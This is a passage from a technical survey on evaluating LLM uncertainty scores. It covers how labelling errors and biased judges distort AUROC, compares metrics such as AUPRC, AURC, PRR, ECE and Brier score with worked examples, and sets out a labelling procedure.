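Random mistakes therefore shrink the distance from 0.5 by the factor $1-a-b$. Santilli and colleagues derive the same four-part sum. The factor also appears in older work on training classifiers with faulty labels, such as *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019).

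The factor depends on how many answers are wrong. For example, a score might have a true AUROC of 0.85, and a labeller might flip 10% of all labels at random. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the labeller marks 500 as wrong, but 50 of those are really right, so $a$ is 0.1. By symmetry, $b$ is also 0.1. The factor is 0.8, and the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.78.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The labeller correctly marks 90 of them wrong, but also marks 90 of the 900 right answers wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, so $a$ is 0.5. Of the 820 answers marked right, 10 are actually wrong, so $b$ is 0.012. The factor is 0.49 and the measured AUROC is 0.67. The labeller's error rate has not changed, but its errors now remove about half of the score's measured advantage over chance.

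Labelling errors are a serious problem when the model being tested is strong. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1 gave only 28 wrong answers out of 539. A labeller that flips 2% of the labels would mark about 37 answers wrong, and about 10 of those would actually be right. A true AUROC of 0.85 would then come out at about 0.75.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-2p) + p$$

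Here $p$ is the probability that a label is flipped. The two formulas agree when $a = b = p$, which happens when right and wrong answers are equally common and the labeller flips both kinds at the same rate. Ielanskyi and colleagues state in their derivation that they assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With one wrong answer in ten, their formula would still give 0.78, but the correct figure is 0.67.

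Random mistakes don't change which score is best, as long as $a + b$ is below 1 and the test has enough questions, because they shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The differences between scores shrink by that factor too. If the factor is 0.49, a true gap of 0.05 between two scores becomes 0.024, and the tester needs far more questions to detect it.

### When mistakes depend on the score

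Labelling mistakes that are related to the uncertainty score are a bigger danger, because they can change which score ranks first. Suppose half of 100 answers are right and half are wrong, and each half contains 25 long answers and 25 short ones. Length is unrelated to correctness, so as an uncertainty score it has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that the labeller marks all 25 long right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. The group marked wrong then has 75 answers, 50 of them long, and the group marked right has 25 answers, all short. An answer from the first group is longer than one from the second with probability 2/3 and ties with probability 1/3. Ties count as half, so the AUROC of length is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83.

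Suppose a second score has a true AUROC of 0.80 and doesn't depend on length. For this score the mistakes are random, with $a$ = 1/3 and $b$ = 0, so its AUROC falls to 0.70. The useless score now beats the useful one by a wide margin, and adding more questions would only make the result look more certain.

Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias. AUROC is too high if the labeller tends to accept wrong answers with low uncertainty scores or reject right answers with high ones. It is too low if the mistakes go the other way. Length is the clearest shared bias, but there could be others. Rare words, for example, could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference.

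To see how much this matters, they tested eight scores on four models and four question sets, and labelled the answers with seven different labellers. The ranking of the scores changed with the labeller, especially the positions of sequence probability, perplexity and probes. They then had four people judge each of 450 answers. The labels from an LLM judge and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent, agreed best with the human labels, followed by those from ROUGE-L recall. The ranking of the scores was fairly stable across these three labellers. Most of the overlap and embedding labellers agreed poorly with people.

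Answer length explained at least part of the difference. Several uncertainty scores varied with length, and so did ROUGE-L $F_1$. When the researchers used length as an uncertainty score, it did well under the overlap and embedding labellers but ranked last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. The setup put ROUGE at a particular disadvantage because the prompt asked for a complete sentence, while the reference answers are usually much shorter. But people normally see models answer in complete sentences.

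Janiak and colleagues found larger distortions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, and labelled each answer once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. These are some of the AUROCs for Mistral on Natural Questions, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (how varied the internal activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
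| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Among the nine scores tested, semantic entropy moved from sixth place to first, and length from first to sixth. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 0.268, or 31% of the starting value. The paper describes this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower number.

ROUGE-L was largely measuring the length of the answers, which is why length had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE-L's labels, up from 0.634 with the judge's. Random mistakes would have lowered the AUROC. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of the answers right, while the judge marked 39.0% right. If the judge's labels are close to the truth, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were right. Random mistakes on that scale would have brought the AUROC down to at most 0.59.

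The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Averaged over the three question sets, perplexity's AUROC for Llama was 0.715 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.725 with the judge's, and semantic entropy also did slightly better with the judge's labels. Adding five worked examples with very short answers to the prompt narrowed some of the gaps further, presumably because the models copied the format. So an old result that relies on ROUGE isn't necessarily inflated, but it is most suspect when the model wrote full sentences and the references were one or two words.

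The evidence for trusting the judge over ROUGE-L comes from 200 Mistral answers that three people labelled. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judge's. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The paper describes these results inconsistently, and in one place describes ROUGE-L's precision as high, although its table shows the opposite. The sample deliberately over-represented answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't give error rates for ordinary answers. The judge was also wrong fairly often on the difficult cases. If some of those mistakes were random, the AUROCs in the right-hand column are somewhat too low.

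An automatic labeller's good agreement with people doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison of scores. Ilia and Aziz computed AUROCs for seven scores using human labels, then recomputed them with many automatic labellers. They rated each labeller by its $F_1$, which combines the share of its "right" labels that people confirmed with the share of right answers that it labelled right. Labellers with nearly the same $F_1$ could produce quite different rankings of the scores.

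They also found that the best scores usually lost the most. This is partly because an AUROC far from 0.5 has further to fall, but that doesn't explain everything. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and lost 0.11 on average even under the good labellers, which is 26% of its distance from 0.5. Semantic entropy started at 0.76 and lost 0.03, or 12%. Random labelling mistakes would have reduced both distances by the same percentage. In another case, the AUROC for the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers rose from 0.67 with human labels to about 0.96 under the worst labellers. Each combination of model and question set had only 100 labelled answers, so some of the smaller changes in rank are probably luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.29.

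### Choosing a favourable labeller

Different labellers produce different rankings, so a researcher who tries several can pick the one that most favours a new method. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three across their question-answering experiments, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with whichever labeller favoured that score most. Thirteen of the 14 scores ranked in the top three more often with the most favourable labeller. The rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 50% for a score based on the least likely token, and from 31% to 56% even for answer length.

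A researcher could produce this effect unintentionally by adjusting the cut-off until the results look sensible, so it doesn't show that anyone has done it on purpose. A reader can usefully ask whether the researchers chose their labeller before seeing the results, and whether the top-ranked score still ranks first under a different labeller.

LLM judges reduce this problem but don't remove it. Their verdicts vary with the model, the prompt's wording and the random sampling of tokens. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the AUROC from a single judge could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which means a 95% range of about ±0.08. Many published differences between scores are smaller than that. The researchers recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the spread, and using more than about ten added little. The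 labelling for all their experiments cost about $40.

Averaging any four independent draws should produce the same halving. It doesn't measure mistakes that all the judges share, and resampling the same pool of judges can't reveal them. Averaging AUROCs also doesn't correct the shrinkage from random mistakes, because the average of several shrunken figures is still too low. A majority vote on each answer can reduce this shrinkage. If three judges each flip 10% of labels independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a true AUROC of 0.85 would then come out at 0.83 using the majority label, instead of 0.78 using a single judge. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the benefit will be smaller. The majority label is a sensible choice for the main result, and the separate AUROCs can show how much that result depends on the judge.

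### A labeller that may have hidden every score's value

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) reported that four quite different scores all appeared to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common human falsehoods. Its standard automatic labeller matches the words of a model's answer to the options from the multiple-choice version of the question. For two models with 3 billion parameters each, the four scores had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. On TriviaQA, with a different labeller, the same scores had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89 for the same models.

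Mittal and Mittal blame the TruthfulQA labeller. It marked about 60% of the answers right, whereas published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. They infer that it marked roughly half of the wrong answers as right.

The labeller is probably unreliable, but that may not fully explain the results. If 25% of the answers were really right and the labeller accepted all of them, along with half of the wrong ones, it would mark 62.5% right, close to what Mittal and Mittal saw, and $b$ would be 0.6. If those mistakes were random, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still reach 0.62, but the eight measured values average 0.53. TruthfulQA may contain many confident errors, since models learn popular falsehoods, and scores based on agreement would miss those even with perfect labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their summary results partly because they couldn't tell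 what kind of uncertainty its errors reflect. Human labels for even 100 of the answers would help distinguish labelling mistakes from confident errors, but Mittal and Mittal didn't collect any.

Their sanity check is still worth copying. Comparing the labeller's overall accuracy figure with published ones takes a minute and can reveal a broken labeller before anyone draws conclusions from its labels.

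### Can LLM judges be trusted?

LLM judges can have biases of their own. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt, a preference for answers in certain positions, and interference from the judge's prior knowledge. It also notes that a judge can be reliable on one part of a test set and unreliable on another, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

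The risk is greatest when the judge and the uncertainty score use the same model or closely related ones. Suppose a model repeats a falsehood from its training data. Its P(True) is high, so the uncertainty score is low. If a judge from the same family has learned the same falsehood and lets it override the reference, it marks the answer right, and the confident error counts as a success for P(True). Santilli and colleagues warn about this problem, but they expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few mistakes. They also suspect that writing style could affect both stated confidence and LLM judges' verdicts, but they didn't test this.

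Probes can similarly gain credit for predicting a labeller's mistakes if the same labeller supplies both the training and test labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers. This helps as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

A human audit is the most direct reply to the objection. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 outputs that found one disagreement with the judge, over a long paraphrase. That is reassuring, but one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, and the judge had labelled only some of the 100 outputs. Even a 2% error rate can matter a great deal when wrong answers are rare, as the GPT-4.1 example shows. An audit is much more informative if it includes many answers that the judge marked wrong.

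Where a task allows exact checks, they avoid the problem altogether. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests check whether code works, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets a set of constraints. On COLLIE, they compared LLM judges with the exact check. Most judges' labels produced poor rankings of the uncertainty scores, because a text can meet the constraints without resembling the reference at all. Only the largest judges did reasonably well, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example.

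A score that works on code may not work on questions about medicine or history. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different scores did best on different tasks. Exact checks therefore give trustworthy results about the tasks they cover but are a poor substitute for human labels on other tasks.

For short factual answers, an LLM judge given a reference answer is the best automatic labeller available, and there is strong evidence against using ROUGE with a fixed cut-off. The labels still need an audit.

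### A procedure for labelling

1. Write down what counts as right before computing any scores. Decide how to treat partial answers, different levels of precision and refusals. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as wrong, and in one of their settings Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions, so this choice can matter a lot. Decide also which answer gets the label. Some researchers label one answer generated at low temperature, while others label every sample and take the majority.
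2. Use an exact check if the task has one. Otherwise use an LLM judge with a reference answer, and ask it only whether the two answers mean the same. Choose a judge from a different model family than the model under test and any model that helps compute the scores.
3. Run at least three judges, preferably from different families. Read the questions on which they disagree most, and correct or remove those with a faulty key. Do this without looking at the uncertainty scores.
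4. Compare the share of answers marked right with published accuracy for similar models. Investigate any large difference.
5. Have people label about 100 answers that the judges marked wrong and 100 that they marked right, without showing them the judges' labels or the uncertainty scores. If the judges marked fewer than 100 wrong, check them all. The two groups give direct estimates of $a$ and $b$. With 100 answers, an estimate of 10% has a 95% range of about 6% to 17%.
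6. Look for a pattern in the mistakes. Among the answers that people marked right, compare the length and uncertainty scores of those the judges accepted with those they rejected. Do the same for the answers that people marked wrong. A clear difference is a sign of shared bias.
7. Compute every score's AUROC on the audited answers twice, once with human labels and once with the judges'. Weight each answer by the number of answers it represents, because the audit includes more answers marked wrong than a random sample would. If the scores change places by more than chance would explain, use a different labeller or collect more human labels.
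8. Report $a$, $b$ and the AUROC under each judge. If the mistakes look random, estimate the true AUROC by reversing the formula:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{measured}} - \frac{1}{2}}{1-a-b}$$

The uncorrected figure is worth reporting as well, because any error in $a$ or $b$ carries over into the corrected one, and the correction is invalid if the labelling mistakes depend on the score.

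## Measuring how well a score separates wrong from right

Once every answer has an uncertainty score and a correctness label, each wrong answer can be paired with each right one. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. In an invented example, four right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three wrong answers have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right answers, and the wrong answers at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

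For $n_w$ wrong answers and $n_r$ right ones, the formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_r}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{right}}\left(\mathbf{1}[U_i > U_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[U_i = U_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The second term gives half a point for a tie. Ties are common in practice, because many questions may have a semantic entropy of zero, and a model that states its confidence may say 95 again and again. If every answer has the same score, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

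### The same number as an area

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a system flags every answer that scores at or above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates from 0 to 1, and plotting TPR against FPR gives the curve.

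In the example, each right answer adds a strip under the curve that is 1/4 wide. The height of the strip is the share of wrong answers that score above that right answer. One of the three wrong answers scores above the right answer at 0.6, so its strip is 1/3 high. All three score above each of the others, so those strips have a height of 1. The area is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1 + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac{10}{12}$$

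which is the same count of pairs, added up one right answer at a time.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. A sequence probability of 0.36 can become a score of −0.36 or of −ln 0.36 = 1.02, and the AUROC over a whole test will be the same. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, set out which adjustments keep the order. Fitting a smooth rising curve that turns scores into probabilities keeps it. Sorting scores into bins and replacing each one with the error rate of its bin can change it, because a bin of higher scores may happen to contain fewer errors. Changing the temperature of the token probabilities before multiplying them can also reverse the order of two answers of different lengths.

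### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are. If the test contained ten copies of each right answer, 100 of 120 pairs would be in order, and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls as errors become rarer. A system that flags every answer scoring 0.4 or higher would flag four of the original seven answers, of which three are wrong. With the extra copies, it would flag 13, of which three are wrong, so a person checking them would spend most of their time on right answers.

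AUROC also doesn't show where on the scale the ranking goes wrong. Call the original score A, and compare it with a score B for the same seven answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Score B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 |

Score B also has 10 of 12 pairs in order. Its two mistakes both come from one confident error at 0.3, while A's come from one right answer that scores too high. The curves cross:

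| Share of right answers flagged (FPR) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers caught, score A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of wrong answers caught, score B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither score is better in general. Someone with time to check only two answers would find two errors with B and one with A, but catching every error would require checking five answers with B and four with A.

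Finally, AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Dividing all of score A's values by ten leaves its AUROC at 0.83. The new values would range from 1% to 9% if read as probabilities of error, although 43% of the answers are wrong.

### Measures for flagging answers

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual measures into ranking measures, calibration measures and scoring rules. The ranking measures differ mainly in which part of the ranking they emphasise.

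The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, shows how many of the flagged answers are really wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The usual calculation sets the threshold at each wrong answer in turn and averages the precision:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } U \ge U_i}{\text{number of answers with } U \ge U_i}$$

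Score A's three precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. Score B's are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 0.87. With ten copies of each right answer, the averages fall to 0.47 for A and 0.71 for B, so B's advantage at the top of the list matters much more when errors are rare.

A useless score has an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied texts. People had marked the passages that the texts contradicted or didn't support. For Llama 2 13B, 57% of responses contained at least one such passage, and the best AUPRC of any uncertainty score was 0.70. When only responses with both kinds of passage counted as errors, the error rate fell to 19% and the best AUPRC fell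 to 0.35, though the best AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.77.

Two mistakes in the calculation can make a score look good. The first is joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. Agnimo and colleagues note that a constant score then gets (1 + error rate)/2, which is 0.71 instead of 0.43 for the seven answers. The second is counting right answers, rather than wrong ones, as the cases to be found. A useless score would then get 0.95 for a model with 95% accuracy.

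If false alarms are expensive, the TPR at a fixed low FPR is more useful. It is the share of errors the system can catch while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of the right answers:

$$\text{TPR at } \alpha = \max_{t\,:\ \text{FPR}(t)\,\le\,\alpha}\ \text{TPR}(t)$$

With no false alarms allowed, A catches one of the three errors and B catches two. If one in four right answers may be flagged, A catches all three errors and B still catches two. Testers often set $\alpha$ at 5% or 1%, which requires many right answers. With 200 of them, a 1% limit allows two false alarms, so the result depends on the three right answers with the highest scores. Ties can also make the chosen rate unreachable, because a threshold must flag all the tied answers or none.

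### Measures for withholding answers

In selective answering, the system gives the answers with the lowest scores and withholds the rest. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers given (the risk) for each share of questions answered (the coverage). An ideal order would put all four right answers first:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
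| Risk, score A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 43% |
| Risk, score B | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| Risk, ideal order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 43% |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ lowest-scoring answers}}{k}$$

A gets 0.20 and B gets 0.22, where lower is better. Confident errors weigh heavily in this average because they enter it when few answers have been given. If the lowest-scoring answer were wrong, the risk would start at 100%.

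Even an ideal order has an AURC of 0.14 here, since the model's errors have to come in somewhere. Excess AURC subtracts this unavoidable part:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}$$

It is 0.06 for A and 0.08 for B. The earlier formula for the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also works with AURC as the area, because both of its differences change sign. A random order has an average AURC of 0.43, the error rate, so the PRR is 0.78 for A and 0.71 for B.

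Most systems would never withhold 90% of their answers, so some researchers compute PRR only over a realistic range. Ye and colleagues stop at 30% or 50% withheld. If we stop after withholding two of the seven answers in the example and average the risk over those two steps, B has a PRR of 1.00 because it withholds two errors, as an ideal order would. A withholds one error and one right answer, which gives it a PRR of 0.38. A had the higher PRR over the full range, so a PRR is hard to interpret unless the range is stated.

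Ties can distort both AURC and PRR, because the software has to put tied answers in some order. Agnimo and colleagues keep the order of the input file. This is harmless if the order is unrelated to correctness, but if the file lists the right answers first, even a constant score would get a perfect PRR. Shuffling the file several times and averaging the results avoids the problem.

One clear advantage of PRR over AUROC is that it can use graded labels without a cut-off between right and wrong. LongWiki, another dataset in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, contains long answers graded from 0 to 1. The grade depends on the number and share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. To compute AUROC, the researchers had to choose a grade below which an answer counted as wrong. For Llama 2 7B, raising this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.54 to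 0.66, though at 0.7 only 127 of 1,996 answers counted as right.

### Measures for scores that people read as probabilities

If users see "20% chance of error" beside an answer, the number itself has to be accurate. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that are wrong:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar{U}_b - w_b\right|$$

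Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{U}_b$ is their average score and $w_b$ is the share that are wrong. Splitting score A at 0.5 puts four answers in the lower bin, where the average score is 0.25 and one of the four is wrong. The upper bin has an average of 0.67 and two of its three answers are wrong, so the ECE is exactly zero. With a separate bin for every answer, the ECE of the same scores is 0.34. Ye and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't jump when an answer crosses the edge of a bin.

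The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome $w_i$, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(U_i - w_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a scoring rule that both good calibration and good discrimination improve. Lower is better, and A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.17.

The table compares all the measures for A, B, a constant score of 3/7 and a perfect score that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one:

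| Measure | Score A | Score B | Constant | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 1 |
| TPR with no false alarms | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| TPR at 25% FPR | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0 |
| PRR, full range | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| PRR, up to two answers withheld | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
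| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Dividing score A by ten leaves its AUROC at 0.83, but its ECE becomes 0.39 and its Brier score 0.38, worse than the constant's. Bad calibration is much easier to repair than a lack of discrimination, since multiplying by ten restores score A but no adjustment to a constant score can make it separate wrong answers from right ones.

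Among real scores, too, the one that separates right from wrong answers better can be less well calibrated. On the largest set of answerable requests that Ye and colleagues used, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.147. A score based only on the least likely token had a lower AUROC, 0.72, but about half the calibration error, 0.075. P(True) was harder to recalibrate than either because accuracy did not rise steadily with the score. Accuracy was about 75% where P(True) was near 0.2, 63% near 0.5 and 90% near 0.8, and then it fell again. No rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can correct this.

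### When the measure changes the winner

In function calling, a language model reads descriptions of the available functions and writes a call for other software to carry out, such as playing a song or transferring money. Some calls can't be undone, so it makes sense to withhold doubtful ones. Ye and colleagues tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and 240 more that the available function couldn't fulfil. They arranged the requests into ten overlapping test sets and used an exact check to compare the structure of each call with a reference.

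Syntax dictates many of the tokens in a function call. The models gave the tokens in their calls an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, and were typically uncertain about fewer than five tokens per call. Ye and colleagues therefore adapted sequence probability to use only the tokens that determine choices such as which function to call or what value to give an argument.

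By AUROC, the adapted score was no better than the plain one. The median difference across the eight models was positive on four test sets, negative on four and zero on two. It never exceeded 0.017, and no difference was statistically significant. By PRR, the adapted score did better on all ten test sets, by 0.01 to 0.05 with up to 30% of calls withheld and by 0.01 to 0.06 with up to 50% withheld.

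Ye and colleagues suggest that the adaptation mainly improves the order of the most uncertain calls, which matter more for a limited PRR than for AUROC. Scores A and B show that this can happen. But part of the contrast arises because the AUROC differences are medians over the models, while the PRR figures are means. The adapted score also has the higher mean AUROC on nine of the ten test sets and ties on the other. Ye and colleagues did not test the PRR differences for significance, and they point out that ten wins on overlapping test sets are not ten independent results.

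Their data contain a cleaner reversal, between plain sequence probability and a version of semantic entropy that groups two calls together if they differ only in the order of their arguments. On all eight test sets without impossible requests, semantic entropy had a lower mean AUROC than sequence probability but a higher mean PRR with up to 30% withheld. On the largest of these sets, its AUROC was 0.74 against 0.76 for sequence probability, and its PRR was 0.43 against 0.40. With up to 50% withheld, the two scores were about level. Over the full range, semantic entropy had a much larger (worse) excess AURC. A likely reason is that many calls tie at zero entropy, so the most certain calls are in no particular order and confident errors appear among the very first.

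Withholding uncertain calls raised accuracy substantially, whichever score ranked first. On the hardest task, withholding the 30% of calls that the adapted score rated most uncertain raised accuracy from 79% to 86%, a result that is easier to act on than a PRR of 0.44.

Agnimo and colleagues tested more broadly how much the choice of measure matters, using 46 uncertainty scores, three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and four datasets. The datasets were RAGTruth, LongWiki, a set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and a set of questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they ranked the scores by several measures and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. AUROC rankings agreed closely with those from full-range PRR, with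 correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, and with those from AUPRC, at 0.86 to 0.99. They agreed a little less closely, at 0.72 to 0.96, with rankings from a measure of whether answer quality falls steadily as the score rises.

Changing the dataset changed the rankings far more. For a fixed model, the average agreement between rankings on different datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13. These values are Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores using seven measures and also found that performance depended on the type of task, although two scores based on the similarity between samples did best overall.

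High correlations across 46 scores mostly reflect agreement about which scores are good and which are very poor, so the order near the top can still change. For Llama 2 7B on the questions about nonexistent things, SentenceSAR, which combines the probabilities of sampled answers with their similarity, did better than answer length on AUROC (0.64 against 0.57) but worse on PRR (0.13 against 0.16). Only 72 of the 2,000 responses were right, so that reversal could easily be due to chance. The correlations are also weak evidence about PRR limited to 30%, which differs more from AUROC than the full-range version does. The choice of measure therefore rarely makes a bad score look good, but it can change which of two good scores ranks higher, and most superiority claims are about scores that are close together.

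### Models of different accuracy

Comparing AUROCs from different models can mislead. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate itself, but a more accurate model also makes different mistakes. The earlier invented batch of 100 answers had 15 uncertain errors, 10 confident errors, 60 certain right answers and 15 uncertain right answers, for an AUROC of 0.70. If a better model correctly answers 10 of the 15 questions that produced uncertain errors, and is certain about them, then 5 of its 15 errors are uncertain, as are 15 of its 85 right answers, and the AUROC drops to 0.58.

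The better model is nevertheless more useful. If a system withholds every uncertain answer, the old model answers 70 questions with a 14% error rate, and the new one answers 80 with a 12.5% error rate. The AUROC fell because the new model no longer makes the errors that were easy to detect. This may partly explain why semantic entropy had a lower AUROC for GPT-4.1 than for Llama-3.3-70B on the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, although GPT-4.1 gave so few wrong answers that its AUROC is imprecise.

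Models can also end up with different test sets. Ye and colleagues left out calls that the software couldn't parse, which removed 168 of the 1,000 requests for one model and one for another. For impossible requests, they kept only the failures, because a correct refusal contains no call to score. This left 215 failures from the smallest model and 37 from another. Agnimo and colleagues excluded 233 of Llama 2 7B's responses to the short Wikipedia questions, mostly because the model had declined to answer, but only 45 of Mistral 7B's.

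AURC is even less comparable between models. With many answers and an error rate of $e$, a random order has an AURC of $e$, and an ideal order has

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A model that is right half the time can't get an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) below 0.15 even with a perfect uncertainty score, while a model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.10 with random scores. The Brier score and AUPRC also change with the error rate. PRR adjusts for the best and worst possible values, but not for the possibility that a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to detect.

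A tester comparing two uncertainty scores should use the same answers from the same model. To choose between two models, the tester can give both the same questions and compare their error rates at equal coverage, counting refusals as unanswered questions.

### Which measures to report

The intended use should determine the main measure, and the tester should choose it before seeing any results.

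| Use | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores before a use is settled | AUROC | Numbers of right and wrong answers, and how often scores tie |
| People check the most suspicious answers | Precision and recall for the number they can check; AUPRC as a summary | Error rate |
| False alarms are expensive | TPR at the highest tolerable FPR | Number of right answers |
| The system withholds answers automatically | Risk-coverage curve, and PRR over the range that could be withheld | Risk when every question is answered |
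| Users read the score as a probability | Calibration error and Brier score | AUROC, the bins, and the Brier score of a constant |
| Choosing between models | Risk at equal coverage on the same questions | Accuracy and number of refusals |

AUROC is always worth reporting, with a confidence interval, because it makes results easier to compare with earlier work. Publishing the score and label of every answer is even better, because readers can then compute whichever measure suits their use.

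## Choosing baselines and giving them equal resources

Almost every paper that proposes an uncertainty score reports that the score beats the baselines. That result means little until a reader knows which baselines the researchers chose, how carefully they tuned them, and whether they gave them the same resources as the new score.

Many papers have left out one of the simplest baselines. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, point out that *Semantic Uncertainty*, the later study by Farquhar and colleagues and several others never compared their scores with the probability of a single answer. Other papers included only a version corrected for length. Aichberger and colleagues tested the uncorrected version, which they call G-NLL:

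$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln \max_{y}\, p(y \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

G-NLL uses greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at every step, and adds up the negative logarithms of those tokens' probabilities. It therefore ranks greedy answers exactly as their sequence probability does. It only approximates the probability of the most likely answer, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations, but an exact search for that answer would take far too long.

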